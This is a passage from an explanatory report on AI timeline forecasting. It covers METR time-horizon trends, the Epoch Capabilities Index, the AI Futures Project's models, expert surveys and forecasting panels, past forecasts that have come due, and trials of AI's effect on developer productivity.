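Even on checkable work, equal proportional gains in time horizon may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and estimated how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 may have come from models crossing this easier range. But horizons kept growing fast above 30 minutes, doubling about three and a half times in the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6.

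Whether that pace lasts depends partly on what caused it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January data, attributes much of the pace to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which developers reward a model for correct results. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power, but they can't keep doing so once it uses a large share. On this view, growth should slow in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month figure from November does not yet show this slowdown.

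### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster who distrusts METR's tasks can look at the broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it with item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that jointly estimate the difficulty of test questions and the ability of those who answer them. A good result on a benchmark on which most models do badly is therefore stronger evidence of ability than a good result on an easy one. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the main trade-off is that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie its scale to anything outside AI, but as a result an ECI point has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of work.

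The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that Epoch puts frontier progress at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its internal version of the index, puts it at 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points would mean one every 3.7 months. Both are close to the recent METR trend, but the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had tested, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The broader index is still a useful check on individual results. When Claude Mythos Preview seemed to have broken METR's chart, Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was not far off trend on the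 ECI.

As with chess ratings, the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Progress across the same models is exponential when measured in hours and roughly linear when measured in ECI points. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. A planner can avoid much of this problem by asking when AI will be able to do a particular thing, which doesn't require a measure of general capability.

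It is also unclear how broad the recent acceleration is. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three metrics that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have focused their training. Progress may not have accelerated as much in law or management, where correct answers are harder to define.

### From twelve hours to a working month

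Suppose an official planning a testing laboratory wants to know when AI will complete software tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings.

She may think a coin-flip is too low a bar. The best 80% horizon at around that time was about 1 hour 10 minutes. From there, a working month is 143 times as long, or 7.2 doublings. Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time for both horizons, so the same rates can be applied to each:

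| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months (January 2027) | 21 months (November 2027) |
| 4 months | 15 months (May 2027) | 29 months (July 2028) |
| 207 days | 26 months (April 2028) | 49 months (March 2030) |

Raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% delays the date by about 10 months at the fastest rate and 23 at the slowest. Many employers would want 99%, and a bank or a hospital would probably insist on it. METR has not measured the 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The table therefore has no 99% column, since there is no measured trend to extrapolate.

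These forecasts also depend on the starting point. At a doubling time of four months, a 50% horizon of one month is 20 months away if Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 hours, and about 5 months away if it was 66 hours. Published ranges can omit this uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend lines to a working year of 2,000 hours, and its ranges reflect the choice of models but not the uncertainty in METR's tasks. It describes the resulting dates as what follows if the trend continues, which is also the right way to read the table above.

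GPT-6 Astra, released seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, allows an early check of the three rates, which imply 50% horizons of roughly 60, 40 and 24 hours by that date. Its reported horizon of about a working week matches the middle figure. This is mild support for a doubling time of four months, because the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was uncertain and METR changed the tasks between the two measurements.

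The official can use the table without deciding which row is right. If she began work at the start of 2026, her laboratory will open at the start of 2029. At all three rates, a model would by then complete month-long software tasks half the time, and at two of the rates it would complete them four times in five. She should therefore equip the laboratory to test systems that can complete month-long projects.

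Progress can also be faster than a measured trend predicts. A research group used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the length of tasks that models could do without first writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the group estimated that the model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, only months after the data for the original forecast ended.

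### Choosing the milestone

A month-long horizon is not AGI, and METR's data don't show what horizon would be. To use the curve to predict when a more important milestone will be reached, forecasters have to judge which horizon corresponds to it.

AI Futures Project made such a judgement for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. The scenario follows a fictional American company that automates its programming, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. A forecasting model behind it extended METR's trend to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers. With median settings, the model gave dates in 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected that the model had undiscovered flaws.

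In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of this model. It criticised, among other things, the model's use of a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, as in the fast case of the growth equation. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months. It passes every milestone within that period, and the current state of AI makes little difference to when. Starting from a horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, the curve reaches a working month after 21 months. Starting from four seconds, a thousandth as long, it takes 33 months. With a constant doubling time of four months, the same change in starting point would add 40 months. titotal argued that the forecasters had not justified their choice of a curve that affected the results so much.

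Lifland replied, accepting some of the criticisms but defending the general approach. The group argues for a superexponential curve on the grounds that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. If such an AI is coming, this is a good argument that the curve will bend, but not that it has already begun to. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. titotal's objection therefore still applies to forecasts of the next few years, where the timing of the bend matters most.

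### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model*, which has three stages. In the first, AI becomes an "automated coder", which can do all of a leading company's programming. The model starts from METR's trend and a guess about the time horizon an automated coder would need. It then adjusts for factors that could change the trend, such as a slowdown in the supply of chips or more help from AI in research.

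In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR), which matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The outcome depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, much as growth in the economists' equation depends on λ and β. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, while in others the process fizzles out until the company gets more chips.

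The forecasters run the model many times with different settings to get a distribution of dates. They acknowledge that some settings have a basis in data and the rest are "intuitive guesses", which readers can change on a website. They also apply their own judgement to the output. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo felt that full automation of coding had to be less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model's later date.

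This openness makes the forecasts unusually easy to criticise and shows how much of the final date comes from judgement. The method is still better than giving an unexplained number, because a sceptic can find the guess she disagrees with and see how much it affects the date.

### How the forecasts moved

The new model's median date for the full automation of coding was initially about three to five years later than the old model's. Most of the shift came from a change in how the forecasters modelled AI research, and less came from new evidence about AI itself. They now expected AI to help researchers less before it could fully automate coding. A planner who saw only the headline dates would not have known that they moved mainly because the model had changed.

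In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again and gave four reasons: METR's new set of tasks, results from newer models, a shorter estimate of the current doubling time, and a lower bar for the automated coder. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought would be enough to replace human programmers from three years to one.

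In a simple exponential extrapolation, Kokotajlo's last two changes bring the date forward by about two years. From a starting horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, with 2,000 working hours to the year, a three-year horizon is 12.3 doublings away, or 68 months at the old rate. A one-year horizon is 10.7 doublings away, or 43 months at the new rate. Reducing the required horizon from three years to one accounts for nearly nine months of the difference, and that change was a judgement about what programmers do, which no benchmark could have settled. The full model moved his median by less, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because it does not follow a simple exponential.

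By August, Lifland and colleagues had become uneasy about the milestone itself and acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They prefer uplift because it is easier to say how much uplift full automation would imply.

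For the uplift calculation, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed multiplier minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. All three methods produced similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent because the same people chose the settings for each.

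The forecasters still disagreed by more than two years. Their August medians for the automated coder, assuming companies go as fast as is technically feasible, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for their colleague Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

In November, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast again, by much more than before. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the group's earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

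The largest single cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which the forecasters inferred that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in Kokotajlo's August version of the model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The group kept the model but discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

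Simpler methods gave later dates. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave the second half of 2027, and an exponential extrapolation of the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028. Keeping only the simulations that also matched a smaller speed-up in May 2026 moved the model's own date later too. The choice of method therefore shifts the forecast date by more than a year, even when people use the same evidence.

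There are reasons to be cautious about so large a change. The forecasters' model gave a very low probability to a result that then occurred, which is a reason to doubt the model, and they say they have only preliminary ideas about where it went wrong. Their main new evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The records from inside OpenAI and Google that Naam relies on point to slower progress. Zvi, who agrees with the direction of the change, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development down.

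## Expert forecasts and how earlier predictions turned out

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who study AI progress full time. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks similar questions of thousands of AI researchers, who know the technology well but may have no particular skill at forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the group's 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, who had all recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals.

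The surveys ask about two milestones. The first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labour, is reached when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. For each milestone, AI Impacts combines the answers into one curve and reports the year in which it reaches 50%. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the results of a fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

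| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then came forward by 13 years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT, and by another five by the end of 2024. Researchers' expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

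Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less than their forecasts for human-level AI. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do specific things, such as fold laundry or build a payment-processing website. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Part of the 13-year jump in the forecast for human-level AI may therefore reflect a change of mood after ChatGPT.

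Experts polled in 2012 and 2013 had already given a median date between 2040 and 2050, though for a somewhat less demanding milestone (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

The 2024 survey also has other weaknesses. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited responded, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its names from. The answers were also 21 months old when they came out, and they predate Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all later models in METR's series.

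### Why two similar questions gave answers decades apart

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so it could also do every job. Full automation of labour should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI, yet in the 2023 survey the forecast for full automation was 69 years later. The survey asked 1,714 people about tasks and 774 about occupations, but both groups were large and came from the same pool of researchers, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap.

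For both questions, respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The time firms take to adopt new machines therefore doesn't readily explain the difference in answers, although Sarma and colleagues describe the question about labour as including it.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering the question about full automation had also first given dates for four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest job to automate may well lead someone to give a later date than thinking only about "every task" in the abstract.

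*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the individual answers from 2023. Among people who gave a probability for the next 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. For full automation, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 clustered near zero and near certainty. AI Impacts had averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, so its 2116 date for full automation is the year when that average reached 50%, and doesn't describe what a typical researcher believed.

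Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions and report a range, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. These combined figures don't show how widely respondents disagreed. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

Answers to the HLMI question also depended on its wording. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought HLMI had a given chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive by a given year. The date for a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. This 17-year gap is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Because AI Impacts repeated its questions with nearly the same wording, the movement towards earlier dates is better evidence than any of the dates.

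The surveys also asked about an intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years if AI did nearly all research, but only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty. Most researchers therefore took the feedback loop seriously but did not expect it to run as quickly as *AI 2027* describes.

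### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs LEAP, a monthly panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Survey respondents usually answer once, and nobody scores their answers, but FRI can score many of the panellists' answers later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) reports the panel's results from April and May 2026.

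FRI defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. FRI asked panellists how likely it was that most of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did.

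The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen. Assuming it did, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date, by which experts give AGI a 50% chance, assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% at around 2057, so a planner who overlooks the assumption will use a date about seven years too early. These figures are approximate, since the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

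The question also asks panellists to predict a future vote among themselves. FRI also did this in the panel's first round, when it asked what share of panellists would eventually judge that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, but predicting that 23% of panellists will choose a scenario is not the same as giving that scenario a 23% chance of occurring. Critics pointed this out, and a comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the organisers for revising their report.

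Panellists also differ widely from one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so the forecasts would still be quite uncertain even if the experts all agreed.

Metaculus is a public forecasting platform where anyone can enter a prediction and revise it. Its best-known AGI question requires a system that can, among other things, pass a long adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, the platform's own list of AGI questions showed a median of October 2032 from about 1,900 forecasters. The forecast had moved later even though AI improved quickly that year. The robotics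 requirement may be part of the reason, since a model that writes excellent software may still be unable to handle small car parts.

A Cybernews poll of 103 published AI researchers in October 2026 is newer but much weaker evidence. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years, yet 52% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small to help planners much with dates, but it shows that published researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists.

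### How "long" timelines became short

The range of respectable opinion on when advanced AI might arrive has shifted. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls an older argument between people who thought powerful AI might be a couple of decades away and people who thought preparing for it was a waste of time. She considers this a sensible disagreement for its day. The claim that human-level AI might arrive before 2050 used to need strong evidence, she writes, and she cites a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

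Ord takes up her point in his essay on broad timelines for Forethought. As an example of a long timeline today, he cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. At the short end, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses might exist by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly exist by 2030.

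In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He also gives even odds that, once AI can do this, it will be more than ten years before it does half of those jobs in practice.

This narrows the disagreement for a planner. An official who starts a testing laboratory now may still be working in 2045, so even if Erdil's median forecast is right, she cannot leave the problem to a later generation. She could still reasonably build the laboratory more slowly.

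Forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions, and they can still be wrong when they all move together. In January 2026, the risk-management specialist Malcolm Murray said that many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was (HotNews.ro, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026, citing the *Guardian*). The AI Futures Project had also just moved its dates later, but it began to bring them forward again that spring.

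### Forecasts that have come due

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985, AI programs could do only a few specialised jobs, such as configuring computer orders. Simon had seen programs prove theorems and play chess, and assumed the remaining abilities would follow at a similar pace.

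Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to interest an audience but too far away for anyone to check soon. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and then-current predictions looked much like ones that had already failed.

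The forecast date for human-level AI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. If researchers always thought it was about twenty years off, the date would have moved one year later every year. This counts against the suspicion raised by the latest surveys, in which the AI Impacts median in 2024 was 18 years away and the FRI panel's conditional median was 24.

More detailed forecasts are easier to check. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. He predicted that models would reason in writing before they answered, that training runs would cost $100 million and that the American government would restrict chip exports to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the post almost entirely right. But Kokotajlo expected the chip restrictions in mid-2024 and an AI that beat people at the negotiation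 game Diplomacy in 2025, and both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

This is an impressive forecast, but the assessment comes from Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Other people also wrote scenarios in 2021, and readers remember Kokotajlo's because it turned out well. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for his method than if someone had picked him out in advance.

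*AI 2027* attracted attention before anyone knew how it would turn out, so its results are less open to that objection. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario with what happened in 2025. It estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, and the actual lead was two months at most.

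The 65% combines some very different results:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged within categories first to stop it from dominating the overall result. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% of the scenario's pace. Progress on METR's time horizons was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which of two curves counted as the prediction. There were two curves because the group had originally published a graph with an error in it.

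*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put the step from automated coding to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. If the world kept to 65% of the scenario's pace, the step would instead fall 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group later raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%, which would bring the period forward to between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

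The prediction that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, received one of the lowest marks. The forecasters had reduced their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so progress since then looked slow. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Measured progress went from well behind schedule to ahead of it within a year, largely because better measurements became available.

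Forecasters who did not write scenarios made similar errors in 2025. Respondents to the online survey AI 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Their forecast for AI companies' combined revenue was about half the actual amount. Ajeya Cotra, who entered her own predictions in the survey, reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Given the common complaint that AI does well on tests but badly in the market, she would have expected the opposite.

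A wrong benchmark forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster's timeline for HLMI is also wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks too. But someone can expect benchmark scores to rise very quickly and still have a long timeline, if they think high scores bring AI only slightly closer to human-level work.

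### Judgements from the systems of the day

In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was right about the systems of the time, which could label photographs and transcribe speech. But his comparison also implied that the problem would stay remote long enough that nobody needed to start working on it. By the end of 2024, according to Portfolio, 51% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. These are opinions about an event without precedent, so they don't prove Ng wrong, but they suggest that many researchers take the risk more seriously than his comparison implied.

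GPT-5 disappointed many users when it was released in August 2025, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been effectively disproved. But GPT-5's time horizon was in line with METR's trend, and thirteen months later GPT-6 Astra's was more than ten times as long. Krishnan may still be right that AGI was not imminent in 2025, since most definitions of AGI remain unmet, but a disappointing product launch was poor evidence about the rate of progress.

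Cautious forecasters can make the same mistake. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The example was chosen to support the book's argument, and events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so this miss would not mean much on its own.

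FRI's panel has made similar errors. In April 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

The same experts did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. Together, their two answers imply that the horizon would more than double in eight months and then take at least three years to more than double again. There is no such slowdown in METR's data. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a sixth to a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it was for earlier models, it is already between seven and ten hours. The model may therefore have reached the eight-hour milestone about four years earlier than the experts expected.

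The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a true statement about what AI cannot do can go out of date. It puts an AI agent into small game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% (*ARC-AGI-3*). The foundation then reported scores of 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

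Those scores are comparable because the foundation used its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a different harness that used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. Developers can also optimize for a test once it is public, so scores may rise faster than general ability.

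Still, a planner in March could have cited the 0.5% figure as good evidence that AI could not cope with unfamiliar situations. Six months later, she would have needed a new argument. If she had designed a three-year building project around that weakness, the builders might still have been working on the foundations by then.

### What the record can and cannot show

Lists of failed AGI forecasts are biased because, until AGI exists, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, and any correct forecasts have dates still in the future. Simon's mistake is therefore good evidence against his own reasoning but weak evidence against everyone who has predicted a date since.

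Lists of failed dismissals of AI have the opposite bias. A claim that AI cannot yet do something is settled only when AI does it, so sceptics' mistakes are recorded while their claims that still hold remain unsettled. Many claims on both sides also cannot be scored, because terms like "imminent" and "far off" set no deadline.

Even a clearly worded forecast may give readers little basis for judging the forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and another gives it 5%. If it does not arrive by then, the first gave that outcome a 70% chance and the second 95%. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should favour the second only slightly, by about 58 to 42. If AGI does arrive, the reader should favour the first by six to one.

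Ten independent results like the first one would favour the second forecaster by about 21 to one. This is a good reason to ask for many smaller predictions along the way, though they are rarely independent, since one surprising model can make them all wrong at once. Anthropic had forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for naming a date, gives the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, and asks for intermediate predictions that people could check first.

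Some sceptics have made predictions that others can check. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply to *AI 2027*, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. "Particularly scary" is somewhat vague, but the second prediction directly contradicts what the AI Futures Project now expects, and the deadline is close.

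The predictions that can now be checked support short-term trend forecasts more than they support dates for AGI or confident dismissals of it. *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast by about a third over its first year, an error planners can correct for. Ng and Krishnan described the AI of their day fairly well, but neither had a way to estimate how long that description would stay accurate.

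## Experiments and field studies of AI systems in use

Ng and Krishnan judged AI by what they had seen it do. Researchers can do this more carefully by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others, or by tracking workers' output before and after they start using AI. Much of this research is about programmers, who took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work.

### A trial in which AI slowed people down

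*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 open-source developers. The developers worked on large, mature projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

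The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers were generally right about which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged AI's effect on their work. A company that surveyed them would have recorded a sizeable gain in productivity even though it had fallen.

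Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also knew much about their projects that nobody had written down, so the AI could not use it. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot. In an earlier trial at Google, 96 engineers did the same set task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error.

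The slowdown is easier to reconcile with METR's time-horizon chart than it appears. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of one hour, measured by how long tasks take someone new to them. If newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as these developers, the ratio METR found on its own software, a task that took the developers two hours would have taken a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, far beyond what the model could reliably do.

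### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

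METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

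Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves no time on seven of them and cuts the other three to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 73, a saving of 27%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

The refusals don't prove that AI made anyone faster. Some developers in the first trial said that AI made their work take less effort, and people may keep using a tool for that reason even if it slows them down. Hours were also becoming harder to count, because developers would start an agent on one task and work on another while they waited. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the new data as a sign that recent models cause "material acceleration". An increase in speed is plausible, but the update itself calls the data very weak evidence of its size, so planners can't get a reliable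 estimate from them.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Most earlier evidence on whether AI could help novices make biological weapons came from written tests and planning exercises. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received no training in the techniques. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

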